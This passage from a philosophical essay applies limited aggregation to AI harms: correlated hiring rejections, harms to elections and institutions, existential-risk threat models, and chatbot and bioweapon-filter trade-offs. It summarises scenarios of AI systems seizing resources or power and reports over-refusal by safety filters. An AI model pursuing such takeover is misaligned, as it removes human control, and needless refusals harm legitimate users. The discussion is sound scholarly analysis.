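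Repeated choices can also go wrong when each one favours the person with most to gain. The blog post *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) discusses Parfit's example of a community of a million people, which can give either one member an extra year of life or every member an extra minute. Many people would choose the year. But if the community chooses the year a million times, for a different member each time, everybody gains one year. If it had chosen the minute each time, everybody would have gained nearly two years. A commenter on the post objects that this counts against making the choice a million times, not against making it once. That seems right, but a company whose software makes the same choice about the same users every day is in effect choosing the whole series.

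### Which losses to count together

The case of the torturers shows that ARC's verdict can depend on the unit we use to measure a claim. The table applies four possible units to the case of a woman who looks for work for two years while employers screen her with software from the same vendor.

| Unit | Losses counted together | What she loses | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | One wrong rejection | An interview | Trivial |
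| One system | All wrong rejections by one model | A few more months out of work | Moderate |
| One policy | All wrong rejections under a rule that lets the vendor's clients reuse her old test results | A year or more out of work, and her savings | Moderate or grave |
| Her whole life | All of these, plus the loans and flats she cannot get because she is out of work | Her home and the career she trained for | Grave |

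Nearly every algorithmic harm would count as trivial if we always assessed each decision separately. But always assessing harm over a whole life could make a mislabelled post part of a grave claim because its author had also lost her job. Voorhoeve's objection to the yearly threshold in the Dutch health proposal was also about the unit of measurement.

ARC suggests that we should add together the losses that the choice at hand could prevent, because the strength of a person's claim depends on what they stand to lose in that choice. A recruiter who rereads one application can prevent one rejection, while a vendor that replaces its model can prevent all the rejections the model would have caused. The woman's other misfortunes still matter, since ARC gives extra weight to people who would otherwise be badly off, but we must not also count them as part of her loss. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues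 discuss arrangements in which existing disadvantage causes further disadvantage. If a rejection now will lead to a refused loan later, preventing the rejection also prevents the refusal, so both belong in the claim.

### Ten employers

Suppose that ten employers each screen the same million applicants, all of whom deserve an interview, and each rejects 5 per cent of them. Together the employers make 500,000 mistakes. The number of people who suffer a serious loss depends on how those mistakes are spread among the applicants.

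If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten employers reject a given applicant is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model and it errs on the same people, the chance is 5 per cent.

| Wrong rejections per person | People, if errors are independent | People, if errors are identical |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 599,000 | 950,000 |
| One | About 315,000 | 0 |
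| Two | About 75,000 | 0 |
| Three or four | About 11,000 | 0 |
| Five to nine | About 64 | 0 |
| Ten | Almost certainly 0 | 50,000 |

With the shared model, about 351,000 more people have no wrong rejections, but the harm falls on the 50,000 who get no interview. Real cases will usually fall between the two columns. If half of each employer's errors come from a shared component and the rest are independent, about 25,000 people get no interview.

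Suppose that, on the invented scale, one wrong rejection has a strength of 1, and being shut out by all ten employers, with the long unemployment that follows, has a strength of 60. With *k* at 0.05, no number of single rejections can count against a death, but 17 people who are shut out would outweigh one death (1,020 to 1,000). A company that reported only its error rate would report 5 per cent in both cases. The value of 60 is as open to dispute as the case of the lost job, and a smaller loss might fall below the threshold.

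### Evidence that the same people lose

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same or similar algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study a mathematical model in which two firms take turns hiring the best remaining candidate. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate ranking that both share. Under fairly mild conditions, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their own evaluators. This is because a firm that hires second from the shared ranking is subject to the same errors as the first, whereas its own evaluator would assess the candidates independently.

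This result is about the quality of the people hired, and Kleinberg and Raghavan mention applicants who get locked out only as a separate worry. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss of total welfare in another model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. But a small total loss could still consist of a grave loss to a few people.

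In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divide the rate at which every system fails the same individual by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. In the ten-employer example with a shared model, the ratio would be 512 billion. They also trained several models on credit and census records, using either the same sample or separate samples from the same source. Models that shared a sample generally failed the same people more often, although their overall accuracy was almost the same. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects, and in the image tests the models trained from scratch overlapped most in their failures.

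Toups and colleagues compared commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with three systems for each of three tasks, on eleven datasets. On one set of spoken digits, the systems got 22, 26 and 47 per cent of the recordings wrong. All three failed together on 12.9 per cent, compared with the roughly 2.7 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. When one system later improved, only 10 per cent of its gains, on average, came on cases that both of the others had got wrong, although such cases made up 27 per cent of those it could have corrected. The study shows that failures overlap, but a misheard digit is trivial, so it doesn't show that anyone suffers gravely from them.

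The best evidence about hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. On average, its models did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications, and employers were then unlikely to consider those applicants further. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were not recommended for any, and among those who applied for ten, 4 per cent were not. If each application had independently had a 41.8 per cent chance of not being recommended, these figures would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent.

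Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4 per cent is about 21 people, and most applicants in the data applied only once. The researchers also had no measure of how good the applicants were, so some people may have been rejected everywhere because they were unsuited to all the jobs, and even a perfect screening system would reject them. The researchers did run 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, so none was unsuited to every job by the vendor's own standard. But someone applying to a realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

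The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that rejections there were close to independent. They suggest that the excess overlap may be distinctive to centralised screening. But the experiment's designers made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and this alone would make their results at different employers more alike.

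The pymetrics data do not cover language models, which employers now use to read résumés. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, report that many organisations use general-purpose models without adapting them to the task, which makes different employers more likely to rely on the same one. Employers that use different models may still make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. The models' errors were strongly correlated, and more so among the more accurate models.

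Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When each firm picked one of the models at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of the 20 per cent were presumably poor candidates. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

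Some errors by language models may be less likely to hit the same person repeatedly. In a test with 210 résumés and four models, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that the order in which a model receives two résumés significantly changes which one it selects. This is unfair to the applicant whose résumé is in the worse position, but that applicant may get the better position at the next firm.

### When a whole sector shuts someone out

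The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that the wrong lies in exclusion across a sector, not in any single bad decision. Suppose an employer interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The policy is foolish, but Creel and Hellman think it does not wrong the applicants, because an employer has no general duty to them to pursue its own interests efficiently. (Racial discrimination does wrong applicants, but for a different reason.) As long as other employers use different criteria, a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. If one algorithm replaces a thousand recruiters, she faces the same arbitrary criteria at every firm.

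On their view, being shut out of work, credit or education restricts a person's life so much that it needs a justification. An arbitrary algorithm provides none, and even an accurate one may not provide enough, since its accuracy mainly benefits the employer. They would therefore reduce the uniformity of decisions even where they could not remove the errors. For example, when several models perform about equally well, an employer could pick one at random for each decision. In the ten-employer example, this could turn many grave losses into trivial ones even if the number of mistakes stayed at 500,000.

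Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of jobs does not depend on how many algorithms employers use. If there are 100 candidates and 90 vacancies, ten people go without work either way. Even under a shared ranking, one rejection need not lead to another, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the top remaining candidate at the second. They also doubt that an interview is worth much to someone who does not get the job.

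This is a strong objection to the ten-employer example as a prediction about unemployment. If the employers have a fixed number of vacancies, the 50,000 people they wrongly reject leave places for others. Kim and colleagues found a further advantage of monoculture in a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. With one shared model, the applicants who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

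But the number of people out of work can be the same whether each of them is unemployed briefly or for years. Ten people who each spend a year unemployed may have moderate claims, whereas one person who spends ten years unemployed has a grave one. Hedden and Raghavan think it is unclear which arrangement is worse. A good shared algorithm would respond when someone gains a qualification, and separate algorithms can also leave the same person out repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, they hire A and C again, and B is still out of work.

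How a vendor works therefore matters a good deal. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and she could not improve them during that time. The 2026 study did not follow people into or out of work, and nobody has yet shown that shared screening lengthens unemployment for the people it rejects.

The objection is also weaker where the number of places is not fixed. If no bank's voice-recognition system works with a man's accent, he cannot get into his accounts by phone, and no other customer gains from his exclusion.

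### Whether any firm faces the grave claim

Suppose ten firms each reject a woman once, and she is shut out of work for years. Each firm can object that it denied her only one interview. If each firm is responsible only for the harm it caused, none of them faces a grave claim, although she has suffered a grave loss.

The objection fits the Harmless Torturers better than it fits the firms. If one torturer had stayed at home, his victims would have noticed no difference. But the woman is shut out only if all ten firms reject her, so any one of them could have ended her exclusion by giving her an interview. An interview is only a chance of a job, which reduces what each firm could have done for her, but it was her only chance. It also matters whether a firm knows that its competitors use the same model. If it does, it has a reason to think that the other nine will reject the same person, which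 it would not have if errors were independent.

Parfit's appeal to sets of acts supports holding the firms jointly responsible, at least if they know what the others are doing. The firms should treat her whole loss as at stake and share the work of preventing it. If they divided her claim among themselves, each would consider only a tenth of a claim of strength 60. That is 6, far too little to count against a death, so every firm could ignore her even though her loss was as great as before.

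That work may be modest. Suppose each of the ten firms has a person reread a random tenth of the applications that the shared model rejects, or 5,000 applications per firm, and that this person always spots a mistake. If the samples are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given applicant is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. The number of people shut out then falls from 50,000 to about 17,400, compared with 45,000 if only one firm did the rereading.

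The vendor has a weaker excuse than its clients, because it can see the same applicant's results at many firms and can change the model that all of them use. Under the rule suggested above, the cumulative claim applies directly to the vendor's choice between keeping and replacing the model.

A regulator is in a similar position for a whole sector. In their 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues note that no single organisation is responsible for these repeated failures, and often none can correct them alone, so regulation may be necessary. The regulator should compare the losses of people who are shut out everywhere with what others would lose under a different policy. Employers might lose a little accuracy, which gives them a weak claim at most. But where jobs are scarce, other applicants may lose their places, and their claims can be as strong as those of the people the regulator wants to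 help.

Creel and Hellman would forbid any one company's algorithm from dominating a sector. The overlap that Toups and Kim found between different companies' systems suggests that this would not be enough, and Creel and Hellman also expect models trained on similar data to reject similar people. A regulator would have to check who gets rejected. In the United States, according to the 2026 hiring study, the employment data that large companies file each year are anonymous totals, so officials cannot follow an applicant from one employer to the next or tell 50,000 people with ten rejections each from 500,000 people with one.

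## AI harms to institutions and groups that no single person can claim

When a shared hiring model shuts a woman out of work, she has personally lost something, even if no official can identify her from the records. Other AI harms are harder to assign to any one person. Suppose somebody uses AI to fake recordings of a candidate, and the recordings change an election result. The candidate has a complaint, and perhaps so do the voters who believed the fakes, but most people would also say that the election itself was harmed. ARC cannot count the harm to the election, because claims depend on well-being and an election has none. The same is true of harms to public knowledge, the standing of a minority, and people's control over their own government.

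### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, sorts AI harms by whose interest a system wrongfully sets back. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of the harms to members of a group with a similar interest. Societal harm sets back an interest of society at large that goes beyond the sum of individual interests. The table applies these definitions to two of her examples.

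| Kind of harm | Biased face recognition | AI that helps officials decide benefit claims |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The system discriminates against one Black man | The system misapplies a rule, and one claimant loses her benefits |
| Collective | It discriminates against all the people of colour it scans | Every claimant affected by the same error loses benefits |
| Societal | Everyone lives in a society that treats citizens unequally | Officials can no longer answer for the legality of their decisions, which weakens the rule of law |

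ARC can handle collective harm in this sense because it adds up the members' claims if they are relevant. Societal harm is the difficult case. We use the slightly broader term "structural harm" for damage to institutions, groups or shared conditions that is hard to trace to identifiable victims.

Smuha thinks the law has a similar gap, because it relies on individuals to bring complaints. A person may not know that an AI system has affected her, or may lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. She may also have agreed to share her data for convenience, although the consequences fall on other people. Societal harm tends to appear late, after many organisations have repeated the same practice. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's national trade board, Kommerskollegium, likewise finds that EU rules miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

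Smuha's remedy comes from environmental law, which lets members of the public request information and challenge some official decisions without showing that they were harmed themselves. Similar rights would help with AI, but they only determine who may complain, not how much weight a government should give damage to an election against somebody's death.

### The restriction to personal reasons

Scanlon's contractualism leaves out some structural harms by design. Scanlon holds that people can reject a moral principle only for personal reasons, which they have because of how living under the principle would affect them. In his 1998 book he allowed that we may have good reason not to flood the Grand Canyon whether or not anybody's interests are at stake, but he assigned such impersonal values to morality in a wider sense, not to what we owe to each other. His 2025 paper gives up the strict one-to-one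 comparison of reasons but keeps the restriction to personal reasons.

The restriction has much the same motive as limited aggregation, which is respect for the person we fail to help. If a rescuer let a woman drown to preserve a canyon, he could not justify his choice to her by citing anyone else's objection.

Besides comfort and health, personal reasons include what Scanlon, following John Stuart Mill, calls security, the justified confidence that certain things will not happen to us. In the 1998 book they also include objections to unfair treatment. A Black woman whom the police never scan could therefore object to a principle that permits biased scanning, because it gives her a lower status than her white neighbours. Under ARC, she has a claim only if that lower status makes her life go worse.

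### Each person's stake in an institution

One way to bring structural harm into ARC is to translate it into what each person loses. Suppose the faked recordings change the result of an election in a country of 20 million adults. Both candidates are moderate, so the result makes little difference to most people's lives. If the average loss has a strength of 2 on the invented scale, the total is 40 million, as much as 40,000 deaths, but no single loss comes near the 50 needed to count against a death. Even with *k* at 1/180, a claim would need a strength of about 5.6. Under ARC, dividing a harm among many people can therefore mean that none of it counts against a death, whereas full aggregation gives the same total however the harm is divided.

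But averages can hide serious losses. The new government may end one man's disability payments and deport another man's wife. Those losses count in full, and an official can look for them as she would look for the few people endangered by a leak of home addresses.

A person's stake in an institution also doesn't shrink as more people share it. When a country loses its honest courts, each resident loses their protection, and her loss is no smaller because she has millions of neighbours. To apply the Sacrifice Test, imagine that a woman can save a stranger's life only by moving permanently to a country without free elections or independent courts. Her friends would come with her and her income would stay the same. It seems permissible for her to refuse. If so, losing those institutions for life is serious enough to pass the test. By contrast, she must surely miss one election if that is the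 only way to pull a stranger out of a river.

Translation therefore works much better when an institution is destroyed than when it is slightly damaged. But slight damage can destroy an institution if it is repeated often enough, and a decision-maker should count together only the losses that the choice at hand could prevent. A platform deciding what to do about one faked recording may have only trivial losses to consider. If it is setting its policy on faked recordings for the next ten years, it may have to consider what voters would lose if elections stopped working.

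That does not settle the case of a person who posts a single fake, which makes almost no difference. Scanlon, discussing a similar problem with pollution, now thinks that an act with trivial effects can be wrong because it violates an established norm that people need to protect them from the combined effects of many such acts. Where no such norm exists, he thinks people should make some effort to establish one, as well as behaving well themselves. If he is right, a company may do wrong by ignoring a common rule on labelling synthetic video even if its own videos would mislead hardly anyone.

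Some structural harms are hard to restate as claims by individuals at all. Suppose AI-written histories gradually replace accurate accounts of a medieval war, and nobody ever acts on the errors or minds them. It is hard to find anyone with a claim, though many people would think something valuable had been lost.

### Claims held by groups

We could also let groups hold claims of their own. Suppose a language has 3,000 speakers. Faulty machine translations swamp the little that people have written in it online, and parents stop teaching it to their children. Each speaker suffers a moderate loss, and the children may do well in another language. But the community loses its language entirely, so its claim might be much stronger than any member's.

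*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which a group and its members may fare differently. Many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, because modern tools help artists produce and share their work. Yet these cultures are marginal within the states that surround them. If AI produced most of the world's culture, human culture might likewise include plenty of good work but have little influence.

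Group claims risk counting the same loss twice, once for the members and once for the group. They could also bring back the trivial harms that limited aggregation excludes. If a group could claim its members' combined losses, five million users with headaches could form an association with a stronger claim than a dying person's. A defender of group claims can reply that a language exists only because people share it, whereas each headache would be just as bad if nobody else had one. It is reasonable to draw the line there, limiting a group's claim to the loss of what its members share and leaving out whatever they already claim for themselves.

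But it is unclear how strong such a claim would be. The Sacrifice Test depends on how far a person may favour her own life, and a language community does not have a life in that sense. Suppose the engineers decide to let a user die because saving her would make the community lose its language. She could ask them for whom the loss of the language would be worse, as Taurek's David asked about the five deaths. If they named the speakers, their reason would rest on the speakers' own claims. If they insisted that the loss was bad in a way that went beyond the harm to the speakers, their reason would be impersonal.

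For most purposes, it is better to treat a group's standing as a guide to what its members lose. When Google's software labelled a Black man as a gorilla, other Black users had reason to expect the same treatment, and each could object to that on their own behalf.

### Impersonal reasons and the return of the headaches

Parfit (2021), in the posthumous essay *Improving Scanlon's contractualism*, argues that contractualists should weigh impersonal reasons directly. He would drop both the ban on appeals to the goodness or badness of outcomes and the requirement that each objection concern a principle's implications for a single person. A government could then justify protecting an election on the grounds that corrupting it would make the outcome worse, without working out what each person would lose.

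But fifty million headaches also make an outcome worse. If the badness of an outcome can count against someone's life, then the headaches can count too, even though ARC excluded them as claims. A defender of limited aggregation who wants to give weight to elections for their own sake must explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to headaches.

The best explanation is probably that a headache is bad only because it is bad for the person who has it. Her claim already represents everything bad about it, so adding an impersonal reason would count the same harm twice. If the fairness of an election has value beyond what it does for anyone, no one's claim represents that extra value, so we may add it without double counting.

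This reply excludes the headaches but leaves little to weigh in the case of most institutions, since nearly everything bad about a stolen election is bad for someone. What remains may be too weak to compete with a life, just as few people would let a stranger die to save a painting. Someone could instead follow Temkin in applying limited aggregation to outcomes, which would give impersonal reasons a larger role but invite a more serious charge of inconsistency.

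### Small harms as causes of a catastrophe

Damage to institutions may matter mainly because of what it leads to. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive hypothesis, this happens abruptly, for example because a superintelligent system seizes the resources it needs for some goal. On the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

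She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked media have made public debate almost impossible, and insecure household devices have given attackers a way into critical networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of manipulation have left them too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

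Someone who rejects full aggregation can take this scenario seriously without adding up small harms to different people. If a faked video helps to cause a war, stopping it helps to protect the people the war would kill, and their claims are as strong as any. The annoyance of a million people who see the video is still irrelevant when weighed against a death.

To tell whether a small harm matters as a cause or only through its sum, we can imagine that the people it affects do not mind it at all. If everyone enjoyed the faked videos, but the videos still made people ignore evacuation orders, the reason to remove them would be as strong as before. If millions of users stopped minding a display error, there would be little reason left to correct it. Kasirzadeh herself notes that not every social risk from AI has existential implications, so a company cannot turn any minor fault into a matter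 of life and death by mentioning the collapse of civilisation. It needs a plausible account of how the fault would contribute. (How to weigh a small chance of contributing is a separate question.)

### Harms that make each other worse

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a more detailed account of how separate harms could combine. Bales argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact to make the total much worse than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. If *h* measures harm, the second claim is that, for two harms A and B, *h*(A and B) is much greater than *h*(A) + *h*(B).

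The main mechanism is that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can use up its resources, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people whose money protects them from the damage have less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong. Bales suggests that a society weakened in these ways might let a few people or companies take lasting control, hand most decisions to competing AI systems, or fail to stop AI systems from seizing power.

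Interaction can change which harms count under ARC. Suppose a cyberattack on a hospital would delay 200 operations, a moderate harm to each patient. Separately, false rumours about emergency services would mislead 100,000 people for an hour. If both happen on the same day, some patients go to the wrong hospital and five die. An official who assessed the rumours alone would find only trivial harms, but if she cannot stop the attack, stopping the rumours would save five lives, with a combined strength of 5,000. If the interaction instead made each of the 100,000 people lose another ten minutes, the combined harm would be greater than the sum of the two separate harms, but the extra harm would still not count against a death.

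She must also avoid counting the same lives twice. If stopping either the attack or the rumours would save all five patients, stopping both would still save only five.

Bales claims only that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. But one harm can also help prevent others. A dramatic accident, for example, might lead a government to regulate AI more carefully. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. This slightly overstates the case against Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries. But people do strike, vote and protest when they see a threat coming, and a forecast that leaves this out will make collapse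 look more likely than it is.

### Losing control without becoming poorer

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any sudden failure. Governments and economies now serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and firms depend on them as workers and customers. If AI could do most of this work, that dependence would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare states in that position to countries that live on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. People could try to protect their place in the economy through politics, but companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to influence politics too. Kulveit and colleagues offer this in answer to the objection that people would notice and resist, but it shows only that resistance would be difficult.

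In "absolute disempowerment," people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads people to lose paid work until they cannot afford to survive. These outcomes are easy to express as individual claims, because each person who goes hungry has a very strong one.

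Relative disempowerment is a harder case. People remain prosperous and may even live better than they do now, but have little influence over the economy or the state. Kulveit and colleagues would still call this an enormous loss of human potential. Under ARC, we should compare each person's life with the life she would have had under the alternative, not with life today. If people could have used the new wealth to live far better, each of them has lost a great deal, even if she is richer than her parents.

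Suppose, though, that she would have been no better off materially under human control. Her claim must then rest on her lack of security and of any say in how she is governed. A state that does not need her taxes or cooperation may treat her well this year, but she has little protection if it stops. That insecurity could last her whole life, as it would for the woman who moved to a country without elections or courts, so it may well weigh against a death. If she values neither a say nor security, and the state never mistreats her, it is hard to find a strong claim for her. Anyone who still thinks that humanity has suffered a catastrophe must appeal to an impersonal reason.

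### Extinction and people who never exist

A disaster that killed everyone would in one respect be the simplest case for limited aggregation, because no one would have to add up trivial harms to see that preventing it mattered enormously. More than eight billion people would each have a claim against death, and on the invented scale these claims would total more than 8 trillion.

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, but those people are hard to include in a theory of claims. If we never bring a woman into existence, there is nobody whose life has gone worse or to whom we owe a justification. The case for limited aggregation rests on respect for the people we fail to help, and someone who never exists is not among them. That case therefore doesn't support claims to exist, which some philosophers might infer from their view that a good life benefits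 the person who gets it.

How bad extinction is depends greatly on whether we count only the claims of people alive now. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors could have rebuilt a long-lasting civilisation. If we count only the claims of people alive now, the order reverses. With eight billion people, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills 80 million more, so the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times the difference between the two wars.

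An engineered virus that made everyone infertile but left them otherwise healthy would cause human extinction without killing anyone. People who wanted children would have serious claims, and so would the youngest people alive, who would have nobody to produce their food or nurse them in old age. Those claims are strong enough to justify great efforts to stop the virus, even though the billions of later people who would never be born add nothing to them.

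People who will live after a catastrophe raise another difficulty, known as the non-identity problem. If gradual disempowerment led to a permanent and mildly oppressive regime, a change that large would affect who meets whom and when they have children. Within a few generations, almost everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are worth living, none of them would have been better off without the regime, so it is hard to see how any of them could have a claim under ARC. Scanlon's theory handles this better, because the test is whether anyone in the position of the regime's subjects could reject a principle that allowed the regime, whoever those subjects turn out to be. But the theory does not help with people who are never born, because they occupy no position from which to reject a principle.

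An impersonal reason to keep humanity going would fill the gap, but its weight needs a limit. If each possible future life had a strength of only 0.1, the same as a false content label, a trillion such lives would total 100 billion, as much as 100 million deaths. Even this tiny weight could therefore justify letting millions of living people die to ensure that the future people exist. A defender of limited aggregation would do better to value humanity's survival as one thing, much as we might value the survival of a language, than to add up possible lives. She could then count extinction as worse than the deaths of everyone alive without making it worse still for every extra century that humanity might have lasted.

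## AI decisions in which minor and grave claims compete

People who work on AI often argue about whether warnings of catastrophe draw effort away from harms that AI already does, such as unfair hiring decisions. Limited aggregation doesn't settle this argument by itself. It lets us ignore many people's lesser losses when somebody's life is at stake, but ARC allows this only when no choice can satisfy both the lesser claims and the graver one. Whether such a choice exists depends on the options open to a particular decision-maker, not on how much worse one harm is than the other.

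A vendor that corrects a biased hiring model takes nothing away from a laboratory testing whether its chatbot would help someone make a weapon. The job applicants and the weapon's possible victims can all get the protection they are owed, so nobody has to decide whether a lost job is relevant to a death.

Sometimes the decision-maker has created the shortage. The operator with the deadly medication advice may really have only enough engineers to correct one fault tonight. If the same thing happens every month, the operator has chosen to employ too few. With more engineers it could prevent both the death and the headaches, at a small cost to each shareholder. The users' claims then compete with the shareholders' claims and not with one another's, and a few dollars off a dividend cannot count against a death. (A small firm that would have to close and dismiss its staff is in a harder position.)

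### Three product decisions

Decisions about chatbots, weapons filters and robotaxis seem to set minor claims against grave ones. The table separates robotaxis on city streets from robotaxis on freeways because they endanger different people. Each claim's tier is based on how bad the harm would be if it happened, but most of these people face only a chance of it. Whether a small chance of death is a minor claim is a separate question.

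| Decision | Graver claims | Lesser claims | Would a better design remove the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict what a chatbot says about suicide | Users who would otherwise kill or injure themselves (fatal or grave) | Adults who want franker answers or help with fiction (trivial) | Largely, if the chatbot responds well to distress instead of refusing |
| Block help with biological weapons | People an attack would kill (fatal) | Students and scientists with harmless questions (mostly trivial, moderate if work stalls for months) | Largely, through more accurate filters and exemptions for vetted laboratories |
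| Allow robotaxis on city streets | People whom robotaxis hurt, and people whom human drivers would otherwise hurt (trivial to fatal on both sides) | Riders who want a convenient trip (trivial) | Partly, since even a very good car will sometimes hit someone |
| Allow robotaxis on freeways | Road workers and police officers in closed lanes (fatal) | Riders who face a longer trip (trivial) | Yes, if the cars reliably recognise a closure |

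### Chatbots and suicidal users

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged a conflict of this kind among the three principles named in the title of *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). According to PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT won't talk to teens about suicide any more*, one of his hard cases is an adult who wants help with a story that depicts a suicide. Altman thinks the chatbot should help. A month later, in a post reported in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he said that the company's restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He planned to relax most of them because OpenAI now had better tools for dealing with users in distress.

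Two weeks after that post, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society put the number at 1.2 million in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. For each of them there were about 666 users without such signs.

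Under limited aggregation, that ratio doesn't count against the restrictions if they save lives, because a blander chatbot is a trivial loss to each of the 666. But nobody knows how many deaths the restrictions prevent, and they may cause some. A woman thinking of suicide at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, and a chatbot that ends the conversation could leave her worse off than one that keeps talking. Some of the people with the gravest claims may therefore need fewer restrictions.

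Better answers help both her and the novelist. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent. The estimate measures departures from OpenAI's own guidelines, not injuries or deaths, and the clinicians who rated the answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

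Altman also said that the company would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from everyone else, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. To do that, OpenAI has to identify them, and it concedes that it must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations. A detector that caught 90 per cent of the 1.2 million and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million wrongly. How much the users' claims conflict depends as much on what the company does after a flag as on how accurate the detector is. If ChatGPT showed a helpline number, the 8 million would suffer a trivial annoyance. If the company sent the police to their homes, many of them would suffer a moderate harm and a few perhaps a grave one.

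Alerts to parents raise the stakes further, because a working alert could save a boy's life but could also tell a violent father what his daughter has been saying about him. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with parental notifications among its protections. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert reached the parent. The product did refuse explicit sexual role play. A protection that fails as the alerts did takes away some of the teenager's freedom without making them safer, and it may lead parents to watch less closely.

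### Filters against biological weapons

Filters that block help with biological weapons also refuse some harmless questions. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its filters against help with weapons of mass destruction increased its model's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, it reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent for a later version. On a hypothetical service that handles 100 million requests a day, the first figure would mean 380,000 additional refusals a day, and the second would mean 50,000 refusals.

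A student whose question is refused can usually find the answer in a textbook, so under ARC neither number could count against a death. The company should still prefer the more accurate filter. If both versions protect the public equally well, the students' claims compete only with the cost of building the better filter. Sparing 330,000 people a day a pointless refusal is a good reason to pay that cost.

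An average over all traffic can also hide a more serious loss. Suppose one request in a thousand is a legitimate question about dangerous microbes, and all the wrong refusals fall on those questions. If the filter wrongly refuses 0.05 per cent of all requests, it refuses half of them. A virologist could be refused all day, and her losses add up because they all fall on her. If the refusals delay a vaccine, the patients who need it also have claims, and some of these may be as grave as those of an attack's victims. Exempting laboratories that the company has vetted would remove most of this conflict, but a capable student with no institution behind her would still face refusals.

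### Robotaxis on city streets and freeways

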